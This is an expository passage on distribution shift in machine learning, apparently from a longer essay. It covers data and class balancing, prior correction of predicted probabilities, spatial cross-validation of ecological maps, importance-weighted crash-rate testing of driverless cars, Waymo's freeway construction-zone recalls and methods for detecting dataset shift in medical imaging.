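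Later projects have chosen different proportions. *SigLino* (2025) used the clustering method to pick a balanced set of 200 million images from a pool of 2.3 billion, and reports that this set was especially useful for training one network to imitate several others. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) instead weighted clusters of video to match the mix in chosen target collections. *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (2026) combined matched and balanced data, because matched data can have the same long tail as the target collections.

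Balancing isn't essential, however. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes a network trained on 161 million images with no rebalancing of clusters. On tasks that need an answer for every part of an image, it equalled or beat networks trained on the balanced sets. Its developers credit their training objective for this, so balancing might still have helped.

A collection can also be balanced only up to a point. *Revisiting Automatic Data Curation for Vision Foundation Models in Digital Pathology* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the method to microscope images of tissue, where two kinds of image made up about two thirds of the data. The smallest clusters ran out of images so soon that any subset larger than 1% of the collection remained clearly unbalanced. Balancing the clusters at one level of the tree also left those at another level almost as unbalanced as possible,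 so "uniform over clusters" is ambiguous unless the level is specified.

### What class balancing does to predicted probabilities

When the groups are the answers themselves, flattening has a particular cost. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease and a developer balances the training data so that half of the examples are ill. For a patient with test results x, Bayes' rule gives the odds of disease as

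P(ill | x) / P(healthy | x) = [P(x | ill) / P(x | healthy)] · [π / (1 − π)]

where π is the share of patients who are ill. Balancing leaves the first factor alone but changes the second from 1/99 to 1. A model that fits the balanced data well therefore overstates the odds 99-fold, and a patient with an average risk of 1% gets a prediction of 50%.

The same equation gives the repair, known as prior correction. If the share of ill patients is π′ in training and π in use, then

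odds in use = odds in training · [π / (1 − π)] / [π′ / (1 − π′)]

With balanced data, the last denominator is 1. If π is 1%, a prediction of 80%, which is odds of 4, becomes odds of 4/99, or a risk of 3.9%. This correction requires knowing π but not retraining the model.

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured the distortion for logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds. They tried three ways to balance the data: discarding cases from the larger class, duplicating cases from the smaller one, and SMOTE, which invents new cases between existing ones. They then calculated how much one would have to add to the log-odds of every prediction to make the average right. The results are close to the logarithm of π/(1 − π), as the formula predicts:

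| Share of patients with the condition | Shift predicted by the formula | Shift measured after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (simulation) | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |
| 10% (simulation) | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
| 30% (simulation) | −0.8 | −0.7 or lower |
| 19% (ovarian tumours) | −1.4 | −1.3 to −1.5 |

Without balancing, the shift was close to zero. Adding a constant, estimated from the original data, to the log-odds brought the balanced models' shift back to between −0.07 and 0.03 in nearly all the simulations. But a constant can't correct predictions that are too extreme, which SMOTE and, to a lesser extent, duplication also produced, or replace the data lost by discarding cases. When 1% of 2,500 patients had the condition, discarding cases left about 25 people with it and 25 without it in the training data.

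Balancing did not make the models better at telling patients apart. In the ovarian study, the probability that a model ranked a random malignant tumour above a random benign one was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing. At the usual cut-off of 50%, balancing raised the share of malignant tumours flagged from 31% to around 70%. Lowering the cut-off to 19%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, had much the same effect on the model trained on the original data, without distorting its probabilities.

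Training on balanced data distorts a model's predicted probabilities, which matters when people act on them. A doctor who will accept nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one should treat patients whose risk is above 10%. If the condition affects 1% of patients and the model was trained on balanced data, a prediction of 10% corresponds to a true risk of about 0.1%. Treating patients at that level would mean nearly 900 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one.

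The problem also affects tree-based models. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* found that their predicted probabilities were very poor in simulations and in data from a stroke trial, and proposed a correction to apply after training. *Interpretable machine learning for chronic kidney disease prediction* reported that SMOTE raised the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities from 0.076 to 0.130 for logistic regression, and from 0.080 to 0.112 for a method that combines many decision trees. Predicting the average risk of 11.4% for every patient would have given an error of about 0.10, lower than either model's after SMOTE.

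*Tipping the Balance* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which models trained without balancing always gave probabilities at least as good as those from balanced models, but notes that it was still unclear how far this holds across real clinical models and other algorithms. The distortion matters less to a designer who needs only a ranking or can apply the prior correction. Balancing may then be worthwhile if it helps the model learn the rare class, though it did not in the logistic regressions.

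## What a test score means when test inputs differ from real ones

Developers who balance their training data often balance their test data too, because they randomly split one balanced dataset into both. The score then applies to the balanced mix, and performance in use can be very different.

In the running example, suppose again that the error in each weight range is 1/n, where n is the number of training examples there. The model trained on the engineer's grid has an error of 0.1 below 1 kg, where it had 10 examples, and 0.011 above 1 kg, where it had 90. Only a tenth of the parcels in an evenly spread hold-out are light, against nine tenths in use:

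error on the even hold-out = 0.1 · 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.011 = 0.020

error in use = 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.011 = 0.091

A model trained on natural shares also scores 0.020 on a hold-out from its own data, and its error in use is the same. Two engineers who each tested one of these models on its own hold-out would report the same score, although one model's error in use is more than four times the other's.

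Every mix of training data has an error of 0.020 on test data held out from that mix. This is because the training and test shares match, and with this learning curve matching shares always give an error of 2/100.

| Training examples below and above 1 | Own hold-out | Even hold-out | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid over values, 10 and 90 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.091 |
| Equal shares, 50 and 50 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
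| Best shares, 75 and 25 | 0.020 | 0.037 | 0.016 |
| Natural shares, 90 and 10 | 0.020 | 0.091 | 0.020 |

Testing all four models on the same set makes their scores comparable, but the ranking depends on the set. The model that performs best on real inputs ranks third on the evenly spaced hold-out set.

This hold-out set gives the right error for each range, unlike the one from a grid that missed a hidden wave, and only the weights are wrong. The engineer can compute the two errors separately and average them, weighting each by its range's share of parcels in actual use. As with weighted training, this reduces precision, so 1,000 evenly spread test parcels have an effective sample size of about 123.

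### Precision and prevalence

Suppose a medical test has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of ill people, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it clears 90% of healthy people. Its precision is the share of flagged people who are ill. With s for sensitivity, c for specificity and π for the share of people who are ill (the prevalence),

precision = sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π))

| Share who are ill | Ill people flagged, per 1,000 tested | Healthy people flagged | Precision | Accuracy |
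|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 90% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% | 90% |

Precision falls from 90% on balanced data to 8% when one person in a hundred is ill, although the test gives each person the same result as before. Accuracy doesn't change, so it doesn't reveal the drop. A useless rule can also have high accuracy. Calling everyone healthy is 99% accurate in the last row, for the same reason that always answering 1 scored 61% on random greatest common divisors.

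The test would need a specificity of about 99.9% to reach 90% precision at a prevalence of 1%. A balanced test set of 1,000 people is too small to confirm that, because its 500 healthy people would produce only 0.5 false alarms on average at that specificity, compared with 2.5 at a specificity of 99.5%.

A developer can use the formula to convert balanced results to any prevalence, but only under label shift, where the ill and healthy people in the test set resemble those the model will be used on. If the healthy group consists of university students, as in the start-up's blood test, the measured specificity may be far higher than the specificity among older men, and adjusting for prevalence will not correct it.

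### Maps from clustered samples

Ecologists face a harder version of this problem when they map a whole region from scattered field measurements. They usually estimate a map's accuracy by cross-validation, in which they split the data into, say, ten parts, train a model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. If the measurements are clustered, a random split puts most test points close to training points, while much of the map lies far from any measurement.

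Ploton, Mortier and colleagues showed how much this can matter in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (2020). They used forest inventories covering 11.8 million trees in central Africa to calculate the above-ground mass of living trees in about 60,000 squares, each 1 km wide. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict this mass from satellite images, climate and terrain.

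With random cross-validation, the model explained 53% of the variation in biomass (an R² of 0.53), with a typical error of 56.5 tonnes per hectare. Ploton and colleagues then divided the squares into 44 geographic clusters and held out one cluster at a time. R² fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 77.5 tonnes, barely better than the 82 tonnes from predicting the average biomass everywhere.

Another test used 1,000 single squares and deleted all training data within a chosen distance of each. R² was 0.50 with nothing deleted, about 0.15 with the nearest training square 50 km away, and practically zero beyond 100 km. A model given only each square's coordinates did about as well at every distance. The satellite and climate data apparently served mainly to identify the location, which helps only where there are measurements nearby.

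Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that a map's accuracy is an average over all its squares, including those close to a measurement. Holding out whole regions tests only predictions far from the training measurements, so it can underestimate the map's accuracy.

To demonstrate this, they took an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth. They drew 500 squares from it, trained a random forest on them and compared each estimate of the error with the real error over the whole map. They repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling patterns:

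| How the 500 squares were chosen | Random cross-validation | Spatial cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| Regular grid with a random start | Nearly unbiased | Too pessimistic |
| Uniformly at random over the area | Nearly unbiased | Too pessimistic |
| In clusters | Too optimistic | Too pessimistic |

One of the two spatial methods deleted all training data within 350 km of each test square. With 500 squares spread at random over the region, the nearest sample to a point on the map is typically about 28 km away, so the method tested the model on a far harder task than making the map.

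Wadoux and colleagues recommend a separate probability sample, in which every location has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The error on such a sample is an unbiased estimate of the map's error even if some test points fall next to training points, because test points do so as often as the map's squares do. Such samples are hard to get. Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, note that none of the global maps they discuss had one. Such maps mostly rely on merged databases, with measurements concentrated in Europe and North America and, within those regions, around heavily studied sites.

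The two experiments are compatible. Wadoux and colleagues also found random cross-validation too optimistic when samples were densely clustered with large unsampled areas between them, as the African inventories are. So 0.53 is probably too high for a map of the whole region. But 0.14 is not the map's accuracy either, since many of the map's squares lie close to an inventory. The results by distance are more useful than either figure because they show where the map might be trusted.

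### Matching the test to the map

*Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) recommends making cross-validation as difficult as the mapping task. The method measures the distance from every map square to the nearest sample, then divides the samples so that the distances from test points to training points have a similar distribution to those map distances. For randomly spread samples, this comes close to random cross-validation, and for clustered samples it holds out larger areas.

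A repeat of the Amazon experiment added two sampling patterns, one with part of the area left unsampled and one with all the samples outside the area to be mapped. The matched method gave reliable estimates except when all the samples were outside the area, where every form of cross-validation overestimated accuracy. Cross-validation can use samples that are far apart to imitate prediction far from the data, but it can't reproduce conditions that no sample contains.

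Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed marking the area of applicability, where the cross-validation error should hold on average, on a map of model predictions. They calculate how far the conditions at each location are from those in the nearest training example, giving more weight to the inputs that matter most to the model. If this distance is larger than the distances that occurred during cross-validation, the location falls outside the area, and the mapmaker can grey it out.

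The choice of cross-validation method therefore changes both the score and the area it applies to. Random cross-validation tests the model only on conditions close to the training data, so it gives a high accuracy that applies to a small area. Holding out larger regions gives a lower accuracy that applies to a larger area. Some studies now publish this area with their maps, as *Crowdsourced biodiversity monitoring fills gaps in global plant trait mapping* does for plant traits.

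This check covers only the inputs the model uses. If biomass also depends on past logging and the model has no data on logging, a heavily logged forest can fall inside the area of applicability and still get a poor prediction.

Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, use importance weighting on the test errors. They generate test cases at many distances from the training data, then weight the errors so that distances and local conditions have the same distribution as on the map. In simulations with clustered or lopsided samples, this kind of weighting removed nearly all the bias in the error estimate, whereas matching distances alone failed when the samples favoured particular conditions.

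An example with real data shows that a test can also overestimate a model's error when its inputs differ from real ones. Germany measures nitrogen dioxide at 503 stations, half of them in the most densely populated 2% of the country. Pollution varies more in cities, so it is harder to predict there. For a map of the whole country, which is mostly rural, the weighted estimates of the error were typically 15 to 35% lower than the others.

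No probability sample exists to check the lower figure, and it rests on few stations, with an effective sample size of only 63. It also gives a square kilometre of farmland the same weight as a square kilometre of Berlin. A health agency that wants to know how well the map predicts what people breathe should weight the errors by population, which would give the urban stations more influence again.

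### Benchmarks that reward rebalancing

A mismatched test can also mislead researchers about why a method works. Mixup is a training method that averages the inputs and labels of random pairs of examples. Selective mixup combines only certain pairs, such as two examples from different classes. Researchers had reported large gains from it on benchmarks where the test data differ from the training data.

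Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2024), in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, noticed that selective mixup, which blends chosen pairs of training examples, also changes the training distribution. If 78% of examples belong to class A and 22% to class B, and every pair contains one of each, the model trains on equal amounts of both. When they repeated the experiments with the same pairs but without blending them, they found that this rebalancing explained some or all of the gain on five data sets. For pictures of birds against land or water backgrounds, the best version of selective mixup did no better than sampling every combination of bird and background equally often.

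Rebalancing helped because in all five cases the test was more balanced than the training data. In a set of hospital records, the larger class made up 78.2% of the training data and 66.5% of the test data, and the best methods drew examples from it 64.3% of the time. In two other data sets, including the birds, the scoring removed the imbalance by using the accuracy on the worst group, so a rare group could count as much as a common one.

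Sampling all subjects equally worked very badly for training a model to sort research papers into 172 subjects by title, because the test data were closer to the original mix of subjects than to an even one. Across methods, accuracy rose as the training mix approached the test mix. This trend also held for a model trained on the test set's own proportions, which a developer would not normally know.

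Teney and colleagues then tested their explanation by swapping the training and test data of a benchmark. The task was to classify yearbook portraits as male or female. The original training portraits dated from 1930 to 1970 and the test portraits from 1970 to 2010, when the numbers of men and women were closer to equal. After the swap, the test data was less balanced than the training data, and the methods that had outperformed ordinary training now underperformed it. The swap also changed the style of the photographs, but the researchers had predicted this failure from class balance alone.

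Blending itself still had some value, because blending pairs from the same class improved results on the original yearbook benchmark without changing the class mix. Comparing a new method with plain resampling would show how much of its gain comes from the class mix. That part of the gain will carry over only to uses where the mix shifts in the same direction.

### Estimating rare failures

If failures are rare, a test set with the same distribution as real inputs may contain none. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, simulated a driverless car on a two-lane highway. In natural traffic, it crashed in 1.58 out of every 10 million 400-metre tests. Estimating such a rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, takes about 30 crashes, because (1.645/0.3)² ≈ 30, and therefore about 190 million tests.

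Their solution was to make dangerous manoeuvres by other cars more common and then correct for it by importance weighting. Write P(x) for the probability of a sequence of events x in natural traffic and q(x) for its probability in the test. Then

estimated crash rate = (1/n) Σ Iᵢ · P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where n is the number of tests and Iᵢ is 1 if test i ended in a crash and 0 otherwise. Suppose that at some moment a nearby car would cut in with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the testers raise this to 1 in 10. A crash after the cut-in then counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. If the car stays in its lane, the weight is 0.99999/0.9, or 1.11. The weights for successive moments multiply.

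To make their estimate of the crash rate as precise as possible, Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when another car should make a dangerous move. The simulated car crashed in 0.32% of these tests, about 20,000 times as often as in natural traffic. After weighting, the estimate agreed with the result of 234 million natural tests. Reaching the required precision took an average of 91,000 tests instead of 190 million.

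At a crash rate of 0.32%, 91,000 tests produce about 290 crashes, but 30 would be enough if they all had the same weight. Unequal weights therefore lose about nine tenths of the information, though the method still cut the number of tests by a factor of 2,100. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks while feeding it simulated traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each.

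The gain from testing more hard inputs depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose 1 in 1,000 inputs is recognisably hard and a model fails on a tenth of those, but also fails on 1 in 10,000 ordinary inputs. Each kind causes about half of all failures. With 10,000 random tests, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is 71% of the rate itself. Using hard inputs for half of the tests leaves the standard error at 71%, because the 5,000 ordinary tests produce an average of only 0.5 failures. If ordinary inputs never failed, the same change would reduce the standard error from 100% to 4%.

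Weighting also requires q(x) to be above zero wherever a crash could happen in natural traffic, just as it requires training examples wherever the model is used. A very small q(x) is nearly as bad. When Feng and colleagues trained their network by a more direct method, it caused more and more crashes, but the weighted estimate was too low, presumably because the network had come to produce mainly certain kinds of crash and seldom others.

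Even a correct estimate describes only the simulated traffic. The simulation covered other vehicles and the shape of the road but not, for example, the weather. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes a traffic simulator, points out that a fixed list of dangerous scenarios can't yield a crash rate, because the list doesn't reflect how often each scenario occurs. Generating more crashes doesn't solve this. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) notes that existing simulations can be unrealistic in how drivers behave before a crash and in the mix of crash types.

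### Results by group or by frequency of use

An average score that weights each kind of input by how often it occurs in real use is the right number for predicting how many errors a model will make, or for choosing between two models for one known use. Calculating it requires a good estimate of those frequencies.

Separate results for each group are more useful than a single average when the mix of groups is unknown, changes over time or differs between users. The grid-trained parcel model has errors of 0.1 for light parcels and 0.011 for heavy ones. A depot with equal numbers of each can work out from these that its average error would be 0.056, which it could not do from an overall average of 0.020 or 0.091 alone. Meyer and Pebesma similarly argue that a single accuracy figure for a global map hides differences between continents and is of little value to someone interested in one region.

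Group results also matter when a good average could hide poor performance for a few people. If the inputs within each group stay similar, the average error for any mix of the same groups can't exceed the worst group's error. Reducing the worst group's error is therefore a sensible goal for a developer who can't predict the mix, but that error is a poor estimate of the error in typical use.

Safety testing often needs both kinds of result. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests for driverless cars. The first, like a driving test for people, checks separate skills, such as following another car or responding when one cuts in. The second estimates the crash rate in realistic traffic, using the same kind of oversampling and weighting as Feng and colleagues.

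*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* evaluates Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on both individual driving skills and crash rate. The system passed 6 of 14 skills and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. Developers can see what to fix from the skill results, but the count of 6 out of 14 weights every skill equally, however often drivers need it. The crash rate accounts for that frequency but doesn't by itself identify the missing skills.

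Liu and colleagues also cite a finding that more than 90% of crashes involving driverless cars happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A test made up only of extreme cases would therefore miss most of these crashes. The finding doesn't show that ordinary conditions are riskier per mile, because most driving takes place in them.

Reporting error rates by group takes more test data. If 10,000 examples are enough to estimate one error rate to within 0.01, doing the same for 20 groups takes 200,000. With fewer examples, the worst group tends to look worse than it is. Suppose all 20 groups have a true error rate of 10% and the test set has 100 examples from each. The highest measured rate will typically be about 16%, just by chance. Testing that group again on new examples gives an unbiased estimate.

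## Shifts met by deployed systems

A model can perform worse after deployment because its training data held few examples like the new inputs, because it held none, or because the relation between input and output has changed. Each cause needs a different remedy. Published accounts of failures usually report how much performance dropped, but often give too little detail to identify the cause.

### A maternal-risk model in Nigeria

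Yesil (2026), in *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care*, describes a model that sorts pregnant women by health risk. Its inputs are age, blood pressure, heart rate, blood glucose, body temperature and three quantities that describe blood flow. A logistic regression combines the predictions of three kinds of classifier. Researchers trained the model on public Asian data sets and tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria.

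| Measure | Asian data | Nigerian records |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.964 | 0.865 |
| Sensitivity at 80% specificity | 95.7% | 74.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.045 | 0.234 |

AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random high-risk woman above a random woman who isn't at high risk, so guessing scores 0.5. At a specificity of 80%, the model missed about 4 in 100 high-risk women in the Asian data and about 25 in 100 in Nigeria. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted risk and the share of women who were at high risk, was 23 percentage points in Nigeria.

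A different share of high-risk women can't by itself explain the fall in AUROC. AUROC measures how often the model scores a randomly chosen high-risk woman above a randomly chosen woman who isn't high-risk, so pure label shift, which changes only the relative sizes of the two groups, doesn't affect it. Label shift could explain some of the calibration error. Yesil reports that simple recalibration and simpler models, such as logistic regression, held up better in Nigeria than complex ensembles.

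The choice of training data mattered about as much as the move to Nigeria. Models trained on data from the public repositories Kaggle and UCI had an AUROC of 0.920 on the Nigerian records, while models trained on data from another repository, Mendeley, had 0.816. Perhaps the Kaggle and UCI data covered more women like those in the Nigerian hospitals. The two sources may also have used different rules for calling a woman high-risk, which would change the relation between input and output.

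The model did worst among the third of women with the highest blood glucose. Its AUROC there was 0.581, and it flagged two thirds of the women in this group who weren't at high risk. Thin coverage of high glucose is a plausible cause, but the low AUROC doesn't prove it. If the model relies heavily on glucose, it will give nearly all these women a high score, and glucose will no longer help to rank them. The same could happen in the Asian data. The estimate is also imprecise because the group contained only about 127 women. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.430 to 0.732, which includes 0.5, the AUROC of random guessing.

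Comparing women with nearly the same measurements in both places could separate the causes. If clinicians in one place called such women high-risk much more often, more Asian records wouldn't help. If the labels agreed but the Asian data contained few such women, thin coverage would be the better explanation. The Nigerian women's measurements may also have been more alike, which would make the women harder for any model to rank. The reported figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

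### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities and began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix failed to respond to signs for a closed ramp, and eight similar events occurred there on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into construction areas, according to CBT News. Waymo stopped its freeway rides and filed a recall in June. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the risk as driving at speed in a freeway construction zone.

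Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but closed-lane incidents recurred. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 between October 1 and November 9. In one of them, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The department also cited an incident in which a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, quotes the department's complaint of "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets.

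Waymo found that, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. This result is compatible with the ban because the two concern different roads. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, and says it hasn't yet driven enough freeway miles for a separate comparison. The 82% is therefore an average over ordinary city driving and doesn't measure safety on freeways, closed or open.

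Adding freeways to the average would hardly have exposed the problem, because the 11 incidents caused no collisions or injuries and so would not have counted as injury crashes. They were also rare, at about one for every 260,000 rides, given that Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, or nearly 3 million in 40 days. Incidents per closure encountered would be a more useful measure of safety near roadworks, but calculating it requires knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly.

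The 82% figure is a careful comparison for the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo weights the human crash rate by where its cars drive, a form of importance weighting. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8. If the driverless cars do 80% of their driving in the centre, the fair comparison is with the 5.2 that human drivers would average with that same mix. A driverless rate of 1 would be an 81% reduction from 5.2, compared with 64% from 2.8. The weighting doesn't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

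The results also vary by city and crash type. Through March 2026, the reduction in injury crashes was 90% in San Francisco and 62% in Los Angeles. It was 96% for crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 48% for rear-end crashes. An independent study using a different measure found a smaller overall reduction. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the study's rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million driverless miles, and 4.06 for human drivers.

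Miles driven with earlier software may also be a poor guide to how a new version will perform. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raises this point in an interview with Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Even if the inputs stay the same, the average over those miles could go out of date because the model itself changes.

It isn't clear that thin coverage caused the freeway incidents. According to CBT News, the June recall attributed them to software that either gave priority to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. Too few training examples of closures could explain a failure to recognise one, but more examples might not help a car that recognises the closure and still gives priority to avoiding another hazard. It seems unlikely that the training data had no examples of freeway closures, since Waymo had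 driven autonomously on freeways for years before it offered trips there, and by autumn its engineers knew about the spring incidents.

The November recall covers all 4,488 cars. Rivers reports that the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways, which narrows the use distribution to exclude the inputs that the system handles badly. Waymo had changed its operations after another rare condition in April, when an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* records. Narrowing the use is quick and needs no new training data, but passengers lose the service in the meantime.

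### Image benchmarks with natural shifts

Shifts are easier to study in image classifiers, because researchers can build a second test set and run hundreds of models on both. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as frogs and ships. Years after its release, researchers built a new test set, CIFAR-10.1, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers did worse on the new pictures, but their scores on the two test sets were closely linked. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington summarised the pattern in *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions* (2021): a gain of 1.0 percentage point on CIFAR-10 tended to come with a gain of 1.7 points on CIFAR-10.1.

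When the slope is above 1, the gap between a model's old and new scores narrows as models improve. If one model scored 90% on the old test and 80% on the new one, a model that scored 96% on the old test would be expected to score about 90% on the new one. A test set held out from the original data could therefore rank the models correctly even though it overstated how well each would do on new pictures.

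Researchers found similar lines on several other benchmarks. Methods designed to make models robust gave little protection against these natural shifts, and ordinary training often did better. A gap in support probably did not cause the drop on CIFAR-10.1, since it has the same ten categories as the original CIFAR-10 test set and was built in nearly the same way. Tripuraneni and colleagues point to subtle, unintended changes in how people collect data, but do not separate the effect of rarer kinds of picture from that of changes in labelling.

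Linear regression shows how a straight line can arise under covariate shift. Take n input features, m training examples and noise of variance σ² in the training outputs. If the true relation is linear, the expected squared error in use, leaving out noise in the new outputs, is

error in use = σ² · n/(m − n − 1) · (average of rᵢ/λᵢ)

Here λᵢ is the variance of the training inputs along direction i, and rᵢ is the variance of the inputs in use along it. Without a shift, every ratio rᵢ/λᵢ is 1. The average of the ratios is therefore the factor by which the shift multiplies the error, and it doesn't depend on the number of examples. If we train on samples of different sizes and plot the error in use against the error on a hold-out, all the points lie on one straight line.

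Suppose the training variance is 1.6 along half of the directions and 0.4 along the other half, and the two values are swapped in use. The ratios of variance in use to training variance are then 0.25 and 4, and the error in use is 2.125 times the hold-out error. If the variances in use are instead 1.9 and 0.1, the ratios are about 1.19 and 0.25, and the shift lowers the error by 28%. A shift raises the error when it adds variation along directions where the training inputs varied little, and it can lower the error when it does the opposite.

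Tripuraneni and colleagues also proved an exact linear relation for random feature models, which resemble a neural network whose first layer keeps its random starting values. In these models, adding parameters beyond the number of training examples never increased the error under a shift, as long as the inputs had the same overall scale in training and in use. The theory covers squared error in very large models of a simple kind, so it applies to the line for CIFAR-10 accuracy only by analogy.

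Newer networks have much better features but still do worse on unfamiliar pictures. In the DINOv3 test runs, even the model trained on the best dataset scored about 14 points lower on objects in unusual settings than on ImageNet. Compared with training on raw images, retrieval added 1.9 points on ImageNet but only 0.4 on objects in unusual settings, while balancing by cluster added 0.6 points on ImageNet and 2.0 on objects in unusual settings. The ratio between the two gains differed greatly between methods, so a higher held-out score doesn't guarantee a proportionate gain under a shift when the training distribution also changes.

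### What pre-training can and can't supply

DINOv3 is a pre-trained network. In pre-training, a network learns from a large, general dataset before people fine-tune it on a smaller one for a particular task. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry, 2024) offers the rule of thumb that pre-training can help a model extrapolate to unfamiliar inputs but doesn't remove biases in the fine-tuning data.

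A linear model shows why. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the input features, and one step of gradient descent on the squared error changes the list of weights w by

η Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ) xᵢ

where η is the step size and the sum runs over the training examples. If a feature is zero in every example, its weight never changes. Suppose one feature measures headlight glare and all the fine-tuning pictures show daylight. A model trained from zero will still give glare a weight of zero when it meets night scenes. A pre-trained model keeps the weight it learned earlier, which helps if the earlier pictures included night scenes and the relation was the same. Pre-training can therefore fill a gap in the support of the fine-tuning data, as long as its own data cover the gap.

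Bias is different because the fine-tuning data do determine the weights involved. Suppose a model predicts a sign s, which is +1 or −1, from two features. One is a reading of the object, equal to s plus noise of variance 1. The other is the background, also +1 or −1, which matches s in 90% of the fine-tuning examples. With plenty of data, least squares gives the reading a weight of 0.26 and the background a weight of 0.59, and the mean squared error is 0.26.

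If the background matches s only half the time in deployment, the error rises to 0.96. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1, and a model trained without the misleading link would have an error of 0.5. The error rises because the relation between the background and the answer has changed, not because of a gap in support, since every combination of sign and background occurs in training.

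Pre-training doesn't keep a model from relying on the background if fine-tuning runs to convergence, even if the model didn't use the background at first. This is because the training loss has a single minimum, which gradient descent reaches from any starting point. Pre-training may still help if fine-tuning stops before then, or in a deep network, where the starting point also affects which features the model can use.

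Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that pre-training and methods that counter bias have complementary benefits. They also found that fine-tuning on a very small, unbiased set can produce a more robust model than fine-tuning on a large, varied but biased one. The small set doesn't need to cover every kind of input, because pre-training can supply some of that coverage. For a hospital model, pre-training on records from many countries might fill in missing kinds of patient, but fine-tuning on labels that follow the wrong rule would still teach the model that rule.

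### Detecting a shift without new labels

Labels for new data often arrive late. A hospital may receive images every day but not learn for months which patients were ill. Comparing the model's outputs on new images with its outputs on a reference set gives an early warning of a shift, but the same change in outputs can have different causes.

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. If 1% of patients in the reference set are ill, it flags 10.8% of them. If it flags 18% of new patients, and the images of ill and healthy patients look the same as before, the new prevalence π satisfies

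0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.18

so π is 10%. But a new scanner that makes healthy tissue look suspicious could also raise the share of flags to 18% while prevalence stays at 1%. Applying the prior correction would then multiply every patient's odds of disease by 11 for no good reason.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, separate the two causes by comparing the images as well as the outputs:

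1. Compare the predicted probabilities on the new images with those on the reference set, one class at a time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test used here measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.
2. Turn every image into a list of numbers with a second network, trained without labels, and compare the two collections of lists.
3. If either comparison finds a significant difference, estimate the prevalence in the new images. Then resample the reference set, whose labels are known, until it has the same prevalence.
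4. Compare the images again. If the difference has gone, the cause is prevalence shift. If it remains, there is a covariate shift. Prevalence has changed too if the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer differ after it.

The comparison in step 2 uses the maximum mean discrepancy. For new images a and reference images b, and a formula k for the similarity of two images,

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

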